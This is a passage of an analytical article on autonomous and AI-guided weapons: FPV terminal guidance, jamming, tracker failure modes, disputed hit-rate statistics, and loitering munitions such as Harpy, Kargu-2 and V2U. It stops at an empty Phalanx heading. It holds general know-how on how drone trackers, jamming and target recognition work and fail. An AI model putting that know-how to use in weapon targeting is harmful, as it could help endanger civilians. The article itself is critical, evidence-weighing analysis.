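Estonia's defence minister has counted 39 entries by Ukrainian drones into Estonian airspace (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). Six drones fell in the country, including one that struck a power plant's chimney. In one night in November, at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states during strikes on Russia, and NATO scrambled jets (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026). Spoofing plausibly explains many of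 these cases, but probably not all. Estonia also lists human or technical errors in setting the routes among the possible causes, and no navigation system can correct a route that somebody entered wrongly.

Nobody in Ukraine appears to have chosen a Latvian fuel depot as a target, although a person normally does select the target of a cruise missile or long-range drone before launch, usually as a point on a map. The navigation software only has to get the weapon there. A weapon that only flies to a preselected target is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, unlike a V2U that is searching for its own targets. The software doesn't check what is at the selected point, so if a warehouse has become a shelter since the last photograph, the drone will still fly to it. Homing in on an object that a person has picked out is a separate function.

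The person deciding has intelligence reports and reference photographs, which may be months old. They normally have no live picture of the place at the moment of impact, and no way to know during the flight that the weapon has gone off course.

Operators can call off an attack only while the drone can still receive orders. A Geran-5 flying 1,000 kilometres at cruising speed is in the air for more than two hours, which gives them plenty of time if the link holds. Russia has begun fitting some attack drones with radio modems that can pass signals along a chain, and Beskrestnov suspects that hidden repeaters in Kyiv let operators adjust flights in real time. But a drone that can find its own way doesn't need a link to reach its target, so militaries have one less practical reason to keep a person in contact with it.

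Navigation software can estimate how large its own error might be, so commanders could set a drone in advance to abandon an attack if that estimate exceeds the distance from the target to the nearest houses. This would help after a long flight through fog or over open water. It might not help against spoofing unless the drone also checks its satellite position against its camera images, because the software can calculate a small error around a false position.

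## Drones that follow a target the operator has chosen

A pilot usually steers a first-person-view (FPV) drone into its target by video, but in Ukraine the radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres. One solution is terminal guidance, which steers the drone automatically during the last part of the flight. The pilot marks an object on the screen, and onboard software tracks it and flies the drone into it even if the link is lost. Ukrainian forces use such drones in combat.

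### Why the link fails near the target

A drone close to its target is usually far from its pilot and close to any jammer that protects the target. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 8 kilometres away, the jammer is 200 metres away and both transmit with equal power, the jammer's signal is 1,600 (40²) times stronger than the pilot's when it reaches the drone. Good radio design makes up only part of that difference.

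A small jammer can therefore protect the area around a single vehicle. These Russian "protection bubbles" have a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, according to Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025), which is based on dozens of interviews. The Christian Science Monitor reported that armies once kept jammers for their most valuable equipment, but that by 2024 jammers were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles.

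A drone can also lose its link to the pilot when it descends to hit a truck, because a low hill or a row of houses can block the signal. Even a working link can be slow. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, during which a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 60 to 90 metres and a truck travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves about 30 to 40 metres.

Both armies also use drones that trail a thin optical fibre, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Jammers can't affect the fibre, so the pilot keeps the video feed until impact. But the fibre can snag, and its length limits the drone's range.

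### From a marked object to a hit

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated its guidance module to CSIS. The pilot found a moving truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took over flying the drone. One algorithm tracked the truck and another controlled the drone, while a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline.

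The simplest tracker stores the patch of pixels inside the square. When the next frame arrives, perhaps a twenty-fifth of a second later, the software compares the patch with the new picture at many nearby positions and moves the square to the best match. The Tomahawk's computer does something similar when it slides a picture grid over a stored map. The flight software then steers the drone towards the square. If the target is moving, the software can turn the drone until the target stays at a constant angle, because two objects that approach each other at a constant angle will collide.

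A plain pixel tracker doesn't classify what is inside the square, so it would follow a cow as readily as a tank. Engineers can write such a tracker entirely as explicit rules. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this tracking to the autofocus that ordinary cameras have had for years, and quotes Bondar, who suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in drones.

The software also has to keep updating the stored patch during the approach, because the truck's image doubles in width between 600 and 300 metres. Each update can let in a little of the background. A 20-second approach at 25 frames a second contains 500 frames, so an error of a tenth of a pixel per frame, always in the same direction, would move the square 50 pixels, perhaps onto the hedge beside the truck.

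Other trackers add a learned classifier that searches each frame for objects of the right kind. If a truck moving at 15 metres per second disappears behind trees for four seconds, a pixel tracker may lock onto the leaves, while a tracker with a classifier can predict that the truck will reappear about 60 metres farther on and search for a truck there. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that one of the biggest changes in his company's AI was the ability to recognise a target as it passes through shadows or treelines.

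The classifier recognises kinds of object, not individual trucks, so if a second truck is near where the first should reappear, the software may pick the wrong one. CSIS describes another Ukrainian module, ZIR, whose labels include infantry, trucks, tanks and civilian cars, but a car's shape doesn't indicate who is driving it. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software could distinguish a tank from a human, but that the problem of distinguishing a soldier from a civilian "has not been solved".

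### Where the 70–80% figure comes from

The most widely repeated number about these drones is CSIS's estimate that automatic guidance raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The only basis CSIS gives is that multiple interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct. It doesn't give the number of flights, the dates or the types of target. The estimate is informed opinion, partly from people who sell the product, rather than a measurement.

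The baseline success rate also depends on the pilot. According to the same CSIS study, the rate is 10 to 15% for most missions with small, cheap FPV drones, but highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. A rate of 70 to 80% is 1.4 to 2.7 times as high as theirs, not the "three to four times" that CSIS reports. CSIS adds that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. That may be the same estimate in another form, because the average number of drones per hit is one divided by the hit rate. A rate of 12% gives about eight drones, and 75% gives 1.3.

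Breaking Defense (2025) combined this figure with Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year, and claimed "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if half the drones become four times as likely to hit and the rest don't change, the average hit rate rises only 2.5-fold. A twelvefold increase would also require nearly five times as many drones.

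The Fourth Law has published similar figures. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that preliminary results from one brigade showed the hit rate rising from 20% to 80%. In September 2025 he said the module made strikes two to four times as effective, Litnarovych reported. *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) reports the same range from April 2026, when another manufacturer adopted the module. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the first ten test launches all hit, though a system with a true hit rate of 75% would also achieve this about one time in 18.

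Soldiers disagree about how well the guidance works. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, whose 58th Brigade had used The Fourth Law's module since March 2025, called it "a system that really works" in a statement that dev.ua published with the company's product news. In the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a pilot from the 58th, call sign Mex, described a tank he could not have hit without automatic guidance. But Euromaidan Press, summarising a Forbes article, quotes a sceptic who argues that a skilled pilot with well-adjusted equipment can also reach 80%. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, a pilot from the 110th Brigade described AI targeting in September 2025 as unfinished and poor against moving vehicles.

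Whether a strike counts as a success also depends on its purpose. *Ukranian Drones*, a reposted press report, describes a Bumblebee drone's attack on a warehouse in 2025, after piloted drones had missed it. The drone lost its link during the dive, continued by itself and exploded against an outer wall. The guidance had worked, but the reporter couldn't establish whether the drone had harmed any Russian soldiers. The soldier who launched it expected the Russians to move.

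### Official counts and large orders

Ukraine's official figures count hits but not attempts, so they can't be used to calculate a hit rate. The defence ministry reported 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025 (Kyiv Post, *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*, 2026). In June 2026 it reported more than 800,000 verified targets hit since January (Glavnoe.in.ua, *Дрони стали головною зброєю*, 2026). In September, Mykhailo Fedorov, by then the former defence minister, put drones' share of all battlefield strikes at 95% (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). That share could rise just because the army fires fewer shells.

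Kyiv planned to buy 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, according to Reuters, so the confirmed strikes that year give a rough hit rate of about 18 for every 100 drones. That is within CSIS's range for drones without guidance, but the match may be a coincidence, because the strikes include those by bomber drones, which can attack many times, and the army won't have flown every drone it planned to buy.

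Strikes were then about twice as frequent in the first half of 2026. Better guidance may have contributed, but other possible explanations include more drones, fibre-optic links, more experienced pilots or a change from counting strikes to counting targets. The defence ministry also tested new FPV drones under jamming that year, according to UNN (2026). Such trials could show how much guidance helps if the ministry flew the same drones with and without it and published both sets of results.

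The evidence that the technology has spread is much better. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of that year's total. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range "middle-strike" drones to spring 2026. RSIS (2026) cites another count of hits, an assessment by analysts that these longer-range drones struck Russian logistics vehicles 130 times in May 2026.

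The Fourth Law's module costs around $50 to $100, according to CSIS. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025) reports that the company says it adds 10–20% to the drone's price. The low price explains why an army might buy the module without waiting for good data. If guidance makes a drone 20% more expensive, the cost per hit stays the same when the hit rate rises from 20% to 24%. Any larger gain saves money, even if it is far below the maker's claim. By July 2026 the module was also in the Kolibri, a drone in the Ukrainian state catalogue, DroneXL (2026) reports.

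Auterion, a Swiss-US company, announced in July 2025 that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits under a $50 million Pentagon contract, or about $1,500 each if the contract covered nothing else. The company told Reuters that the kits can track and hit targets up to a kilometre away. A year later it began delivering 50,000 Shrike drones fitted with its kits (Auterion (2026)). Janes (2026) names Germany as the funder, citing a defence source. These orders show that governments believe in the product, but neither delivery figures nor strike counts measure how often the drones hit their targets.

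### Helsing's HX-2 at the front

Helsing, the German company behind the Centaur AI pilot, also makes the HX-2, an attack drone with a range of 100 kilometres. Its early record in Ukraine was poor. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported on a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025. According to Kyiv Post's account, only 25% of HX-2s had launched in frontline tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. Espreso adds that this was partly due to mechanical problems with the launch catapult.

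Helsing had promised mid-flight guidance, terminal guidance and visual target acquisition on both the HX-2 and its older HF-1. According to both accounts, some of the drones Ukraine received lacked some of their AI software, but the accounts differ on how much. Kyiv Post reported that the drones "lacked all the AI components necessary", while Espreso reported only that they didn't have every feature installed.

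Helsing (2026) replied the same day that the HX-2 had passed frontline tests and achieved hit rates at or very close to 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Both sets of figures could be true. If only a quarter of the drones launch but all of those hit their targets, the hit rate is 100% of the drones that fly and 25% of those that operators try to launch. The military tests abroad may also have had much less jamming.

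A reporter for DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) watched a crew use the HX-2 near Pokrovsk. The motor didn't start at first. By the time the drone was in the air, clouds had moved in. The pilot had trouble navigating, and the crew aborted the flight. The reporter wasn't there for the next deployment, when the weather was better and the crew hit a truck. Another drone filmed the strike.

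Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and it didn't answer a question about the current hit rate. This was more cautious than its January statement, which called the drone's frontline performance "documented". The unit's senior sergeant said the older HF-1 had hit more than 50% of its targets in the area after a bad start. His figure is useful because it comes from a user, but it may include targets that took several drones to hit. It may also be weak evidence about terminal guidance, since the HF-1 was one of the two models with missing AI components.

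### How a lock goes wrong

By late 2023 Russia and Ukraine were both advertising drones that could track targets, but neither got them to work well enough for combat, according to Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't*. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, the Institute for the Study of War reports. The video doesn't show why, but at close range the debris may have matched the stored picture better than the vehicle did.

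Smoke causes similar problems. If an earlier strike has left the target burning, a pixel tracker may lose the vehicle and follow the edge of the drifting smoke. A tracker with a classifier can continue towards the vehicle's predicted position, but the prediction gets worse the longer the vehicle stays hidden.

Decoys are a problem even when the tracker works perfectly. If the pilot marks an inflatable tank, the drone will fly accurately into it, and the video may look like a hit. CSIS is inconsistent on whether recognition software helps. In its summary, it credits AI software with countering decoys that fool the human eye, but in a later chapter it describes decoys as one of the most pressing challenges and notes that they confuse both algorithms and people. The second view is safer, because once software can learn to spot a known decoy, the enemy can build a different one.

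Cheap cameras limit the detail available to both the software and the pilot. At 600 metres, a camera with a 90-degree view and an image 640 pixels wide covers a strip 1,200 metres across. Each pixel covers nearly two metres, so a six-metre truck is about three pixels long. At 100 metres the same truck spans 19 pixels. A narrower view or a better sensor helps, but enlarging the picture on the screen doesn't add detail.

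The classifier may also be used on scenes unlike its training pictures. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine's huge stock of battlefield video comes mostly from cheap analogue cameras, and Euromaidan Press describes systems that have difficulty following soldiers in woodland. Weather can disrupt a system even on an uncluttered practice range. In one test that the Kyiv Independent describes, light rain blurred the camera of a drone that was using reference pictures to find a parked car. The drone flew off course for about 20 minutes before recovering.

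### Twenty seconds after the lock

If a pilot locks a drone onto a military truck 600 metres away and the drone flies at 30 metres per second, it will hit the truck 20 seconds later. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers 100 metres in that time, so someone who was hidden behind a house when the pilot locked on can be next to the truck at impact. If the link has failed, the pilot may not see the cyclist, and nobody can call off the attack.

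The risk grows with the time the drone flies alone. If civilian cars pass the target at random, on average one every two minutes, the chance that at least one arrives before impact is:

chance = 1 − e^(−flight time ÷ 120 seconds)

| Example | Distance after lock | Speed | Time to impact | Chance that a car arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Fourth Law's module | 500 m | 30 m/s | 17 s | 13% |
| The example above | 600 m | 30 m/s | 20 s | 15% |
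| Auterion's kit | 1,000 m | 30 m/s | 33 s | 24% |
| HX-2 | 1,000 m | 61 m/s | 16 s | 13% |
| ZIR | 3,000 m | 30 m/s | 100 s | 57% |

The distances are the longest the makers give, except for the HX-2's, which is an assumption. The HX-2's speed comes from Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone as Ukraine already destroys Russian equipment* (2025), and the other speeds are assumptions. The table shows that a longer lock range, which makers advertise as an improvement, also leaves more time for the scene to change.

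In principle, the software could break off the attack if a person appeared. But it can't reliably tell a civilian from a soldier, and a rule to break off whenever anyone was near a military truck would cancel most attacks on such trucks. The designers would also have to decide where an armed drone with no link to its operator should go after breaking off.

Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says that people designate the targets and machines only handle the terminal guidance, as with a fire-and-forget missile (SOFREP). He is right that this is a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions. The comparison also extends to artillery shells, which nobody can recall and which take about a minute to reach a target 20 kilometres away. An FPV drone without guidance isn't necessarily safer, because it may crash anywhere nearby when it loses its link.

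However, a decision that was sound when the pilot made it can be wrong by the time the drone hits. A soldier may have dropped his weapon and raised his hands, or an ambulance may have stopped beside the targeted truck. A pilot told DW that the HX-2 can't detect whether a target has already been destroyed, so it could hit a wreck just as rescuers reach it. Shells carry the same risk, so this is no reason to object to guided drones in particular. But it is a good reason to prefer a fibre-optic drone near civilians, because its pilot can still turn it away.

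A tracking error differs from a missed shot. A shell that misses lands near the point the crew aimed at, but a drone whose tracker jumps from a truck to a bus flies accurately into the bus, which no person selected. The pilot's choice covers the final target only as long as the tracker stays on the right object.

### The pilot's choice and the time to reverse it

On most of these drones the pilot selects the target, unlike the Russian Molniya that reportedly chose its own when it killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 (LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026)). But software increasingly suggests a target first, as the HX-2 can, and the pilot then confirms it. In October 2026 a Ukrainian soldier told Radio Svoboda that the AI can put a square around a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see. A pilot who confirms a target they can't see has no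 independent way to check the software's label.

The pilot relies on a live picture, often a poor one, and any reports from a reconnaissance drone. Guidance lets the army use less experienced pilots. CSIS reports that training on the automated functions takes between 30 minutes and a day. That is hardly enough time to learn which vehicles are lawful targets, though it may be enough to learn how to lock onto a vehicle.

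How long the pilot has to reverse the decision depends on where the link fails. If the pilot locks on at 600 metres and a jammer covers the last 300, the link works for the first ten seconds of the approach, and no one can control the drone for the last ten. A delay of two to three seconds leaves the pilot seven or eight seconds to notice a problem and turn the drone away.

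## Loitering munitions that search for their own targets: Harpy, Kargu-2 and V2U

A loitering munition is an explosive drone that can circle over an area before it attacks. For many, an operator watching video picks the target, as with the guided drones in Ukraine. Others can search an area and attack whatever fits a description stored on board, which makes them autonomous weapon systems under the Pentagon's definition. Israel's Harpy has done this for decades with hand-written rules. Turkey's Kargu-2 and Russia's V2U use learned image recognition. Both have been used in combat, but it is much harder to establish whether they chose their own targets.

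| Weapon | What triggers an attack | Software that recognises the target | Has it selected its own targets in service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | A radar signal that matches a stored list | Rule-based | Yes, this is how it normally works |
| Kargu-2 | An operator's command or, by some accounts, an object the software recognises | Learned | Possibly in Libya in 2020 |
| V2U | An object the software recognises or, on some versions, an operator's command | Learned | Probably, since 2025 |

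### Harpy: matching radar signals to a list

Israel Aerospace Industries developed Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. Before launch, people set its search area and load a library of the radar types it may attack. The drone flies to the area and circles while its receiver picks up radar transmissions.

A radar sends out pulses of radio energy, and its design largely determines their frequency, length and spacing. Software can measure these and compare them with stored values for each radar type. Suppose, with invented figures, that the entry for one radar type covers a certain frequency band and 1,000 to 1,100 pulses per second. A signal in that band with 1,050 pulses per second would match, but a ship's navigation radar sending 2,000 would not. After a match, the drone steers towards the source and dives into it.

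These are thresholds, like the 500-metre limit in the ship's collision alarm. Nobody picks the particular radar or approves the dive, so Harpy selects its own targets. It can do this without machine learning because engineers can write down what a given radar's signal looks like, which they can't do for the appearance of a truck.

Harpy is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, which allows people to set limits such as the area it searches and its target list. By that definition, autonomous weapons have existed for decades. Bächle and Bareis (2025) write in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that weapons completely beyond human control "largely represent a conceptual possibility rather than an actual military reality". That is fair if "beyond human control" means that nobody sets such limits, because people do set Harpy's.

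A radar library identifies a model of radar, not its owner, so a weapon that relies on one could match a signal correctly and still attack a neutral country's ship that uses the same model as the enemy. The signal also doesn't show who is near the antenna.

A later Israeli weapon, the Harop, adds a camera through which an operator can choose a target, but it keeps an autonomous anti-radar mode. *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* (Bode and Huelss, 2021) mentions the Harop as a weapon with such a mode that has been used in combat. In 2016, Azerbaijan reportedly used a Harop against a bus in Nagorno-Karabakh, killing seven people, allegedly Armenian military volunteers. A bus doesn't normally transmit like an air-defence radar, so an operator almost certainly chose it through the camera. The strike therefore isn't evidence of autonomous targeting.

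### Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known case is the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. Here too, there is a gap between what the weapon can do and what it did. In March 2021 a UN Panel of Experts, independent investigators who report to a sanctions committee, described its apparent use in Libya a year earlier, when the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli was driving back the forces of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar.

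The International Committee of the Red Cross reproduces the passage, a few lines of a 548-page report, in its case study *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. According to the panel, Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", for which the panel gives the Kargu-2 as an example, and by other loitering munitions. It says the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and calls this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

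Because of the "or", the first sentence would still be true if remotely piloted aircraft had made every one of the attacks. The second sentence is stronger, because "were programmed" seems to describe the weapons used in this campaign, not just an advertised feature. But "capability" suggests that the sentence describes what the weapons could do, and a drone that can attack without a link may still have had one that day. The passage doesn't identify any strike in which a Kargu-2 found its own target.

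The report is also unclear about deaths. A second paragraph describes Haftar's retreating forces as under "continual harassment" from both kinds of drone and reports that they "suffered significant casualties". It doesn't separate the casualties by kind of drone, and the government side was also using howitzers and rocket launchers. A Verge article included in the ICRC's case study notes that the panel never says outright that autonomous weapons killed anyone. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point, and Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) interpret the report the same way.

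Much of the press went further. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* put the possible killing in its headline. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said that the casualties were unclear but that the panel had implied soldiers probably died. Both outlets drew on Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, who was more careful. He wrote that such an event "would represent" a new chapter, and he told Live Science that the potentially new element was the AI. His wording was justified because Harpy could attack autonomously long before the events in Libya.

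Before the controversy, STM described the Kargu-2 as using machine-learning object classification to select and engage targets, with up to 20 drones working together, The Independent reported. After the UN report, the company denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). Both statements served STM's interests, first in selling drones and then in calming a scandal, so neither deserves much weight. The UN declined to comment, according to a New York Times article held by the AI Incident Database. Finding out how the drones chose their targets would require the settings or flight records from the attacks, which nobody has published.

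### The V2U: reading behaviour from wreckage

Investigators have wreckage of the V2U, a propeller-driven Russian drone. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known combat use to February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. By that May, Ukrainian drone expert Serhii Beskrestnov was estimating 30 to 50 V2U flights a day. On 9 June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence announced that the drone's key feature was its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

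The physical evidence supports part of this. The V2U carries a good camera and a small commercial computer powerful enough to run image recognition in flight. According to CSIS's April 2026 report *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the recognition software reportedly uses a widely available type of neural network for detecting objects. CSIS adds that the network works from contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". Networks of this type normally do assign each object to a class, such as "car" or "person", so this description is odd. The difference matters because a drone that only follows contrast can't be set to attack only tanks.

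It is also uncertain which targets the V2U was trained to attack. Euromaidan Press has described stored images of tanks, artillery, rocket launchers and air defences, but Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, an independent assessment from June 2025, calls the training targets unclear. Armoured vehicles and howitzers look unlike almost anything else, so a classifier can learn to recognise them fairly easily. But both armies also move soldiers in civilian cars and vans, and the drone would have great difficulty telling who was using a van unless it saw uniformed soldiers climb in.

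Much of the argument about the V2U's autonomy concerns the lack of a modem in some later drones. The first V2Us had a modem for the mobile phone network, so an operator could fly them by video. Beskrestnov later reported at least three without one, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. CSIS dates such finds to October and November 2025 and calls the change a "clear transition toward fully autonomous operation".

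Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* (2026) reported that a V2U found in February 2026 had a different modem, one that passes signals from drone to drone. This type of network can be used to control a drone in real time, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Integrates Chinese Mesh Modems Into V2U Strike Drones*. Russia may be building several versions, or it may want the drone to use a link when one is available and operate autonomously when it isn't. A missing modem proves only that nobody was steering the drone, which could have been flying to a point on a map, like a cruise missile. The case for autonomous targeting therefore also depends on the recognition software and the way the drones behave.

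In May 2025, by Beskrestnov's account, seven V2Us formed a circle above Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region, and then dived at cars near a parcel office and people at a market. CSIS treats this as a documented case in which the drones left their planned mission and chose targets as a group. But the V2Us recovered around that time still had modems, so an operator could have seen the crowd and ordered the attack. If the software did choose the targets, Long War Journal suggests that the recogniser may have mistaken civilian vehicles for military ones, or that its developers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as targets because soldiers use them.

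The purpose of the coloured patches on the drones' wings is also uncertain. CSIS suggests, as an inference, that the drones recognise one another by these markings and so can fly in formation without radio. Long War Journal presumed that they communicated by radio.

### Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia

Two cases that came to light in 2026 are more specific. The first is a Ukrainian test near the town of Chasiv Yar in 2024, which New Scientist reported on 10 June in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. Its source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays his account. He said ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to what he called Terminator mode, in which they sent back no video and would attack anything they detected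 in a set area.

Human-piloted drones sent to check afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. It is an inference that the autonomous drones killed them, and the men could have died in other ways on a heavily shelled front line. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) qualifies the claim with "if confirmed". Kokhanovskyy was describing a one-off test, and a Ukrainian commander quoted in the same coverage said his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems.

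In the second, better-documented case, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student, at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports the findings of Ukrainian investigators. Operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular station and pick out its exact target there by itself, most likely propane tanks. The investigators found no antenna, but they could read the drone's unencrypted computer, which held images of the terrain for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

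Reporters saw the computers in two other drones from these attacks, and Nvidia confirmed that photographs showed its product. The reporters didn't publish pictures of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the description of its code comes from Ukrainian officials. Still, stored target types are much stronger evidence that a drone searches for its own targets than a missing modem is.

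It is less clear that the drone was "guided entirely by AI", since people chose the petrol station. Under the Pentagon's definition, the weapon was arguably semi-autonomous if the station was the target and the tank only the place to hit it, but autonomous if it was free to attack any tank it found in the neighbourhood. The recogniser did not pick out the three victims either. They died because somebody sent an experimental weapon to a petrol station in a city, and it hit a wall on its way in.

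Ukraine and Russia are both going further. Former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine is testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-held Crimea, with no deaths reported so far. In August, Russia's deputy defence minister Yunus-bek Yevkurov said AI modules that find and strike targets by themselves were increasingly being used, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik, though he may partly have meant drones that intercept other drones. In September, the Russian state broadcaster RT reported that Beskrestnov had said Russian software can recognise a soldier by his weapon and Ukraine doesn't yet use such technology on a large scale. Recognising soldiers this way would also pick out an armed policeman, or a soldier trying to surrender with a rifle still on his back.

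### When targets are rare

Like the classifier that looked for army trucks on a road, a drone's recogniser is often wrong when targets are rare. Take a hypothetical district with 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military. The recogniser finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

correct detections = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false detections = 990 × 0.02 ≈ 20

share of detections that are right = 9 ÷ (9 + 20) ≈ 31%

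Twenty false detections are a nuisance to an analyst who reviews them on a screen, but a drone that dives at the first vehicle it flags will target a civilian one about seven times in ten.

People can change these odds before launch by limiting where the drone searches, how long it searches and what it searches for. Every row of the table uses the same 90% detection rate. The error rate stays at 2% except in the last row, which assumes 0.1% because few civilian vehicles look like a tank.

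| Limit | Targets | Other vehicles | Correct detections | False detections | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| Half the search time, same mix of traffic | 5 | 495 | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| One supply track near the front | 8 | 42 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 90% |
| Tanks only | 4 | 996 | 3.6 | 1 | 78% |

Halving the search time halves the number of mistakes but leaves the share of detections that are correct unchanged. That share improves if the weapon searches when civilians are off the road. If a curfew leaves only 100 civilian vehicles moving among the 10 military ones, about 82% of detections are correct. Likewise, a smaller search area helps only if it has a higher proportion of targets, so somebody must know where the enemy's vehicles go. Restricting the target type makes recognition itself easier, but the weapon then ignores six of the ten military vehicles.

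Limits also fail if the intelligence behind them is wrong. Suppose the army has stopped using the supply track, and the drone finds 50 civilian vehicles there and no military ones. The chance that it flags at least one of them is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Every one of those detections is false, and the drone cannot determine that the track is the wrong place to search. The calculation treats each vehicle as a separate trial with the same error rate, but real errors come in clusters, because a recogniser that misidentifies one van will probably misidentify every van of that model.

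Speed and endurance limit the area a loitering munition can search. The V2U cruises at 60 kilometres per hour for up to an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. If its camera can recognise vehicles across a strip 200 metres wide, an assumed figure, it could search up to 2 square kilometres in ten minutes, or 12 in an hour. A Harpy can search a far larger area with less risk of mistaking a civilian object for a target, because civilian transmitters resemble air-defence radars far less often than civilian vans resemble army ones.

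### What a commander can know at launch

When any of these three weapons searches by itself, people select an area and a description of the target, and the software selects the object. For Harpy, the description is a list of radar signals. For the V2U, and for the Kargu-2 if its autonomous mode exists, it is whatever the classifier learned from its training pictures. The commander may know the name of the class but not everything the software will put in it. When an operator flies a Kargu-2 or a V2U by video, the operator selects the target. Someone examining the wreckage may be unable to tell whether the operator or the software made the selection.

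Before launching a Harpy, a commander can find out which radars are in its library, which of them the enemy has in the area, and whether anyone else there uses the same models. That is a fairly good basis for a decision, though it leaves out who will be near the radar. A commander launching a V2U would need to know the classifier's error rates in similar terrain and weather, and the mix of traffic on the road that day. The error rates alone aren't enough, because the same recogniser was right 31% of the time in the whole district and 90% of the time on the supply track.

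That knowledge also gets older during the flight. If a reconnaissance picture is 40 minutes old at launch, and the drone takes 30 minutes to arrive and searches for another 20, the picture can be an hour and a half old when the drone attacks. Bode and Huelss, drawing on earlier work by Roff and Moyes, say that accurate information and the capacity for timely intervention strengthen human control. If a V2U has no modem, its operator cannot intervene after launch. The commander can limit its search to five minutes instead of 20, but has to set that limit before knowing what the drone will find.

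## The Phalanx naval gun

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that protects a warship from missiles, aircraft and small boats that have got past its other defences. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it follows hand-written rules to find, assess, track and fire at targets without waiting for approval. The Phalanx entered service in 1980 on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea, and US destroyers have fired it in combat in the 2020s.

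Sailors call the Phalanx CIWS, pronounced "sea-whiz", for close-in weapon system. The US Navy's official fact file, *MK 15* (2021), calls it the only deployed gun of this type that can carry out the whole sequence by itself. This is doubtful, because the Dutch Goalkeeper is also fully automatic. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* counts about 900 Phalanx guns in 22 navies by early 2007.

### From radar echo to cease-fire

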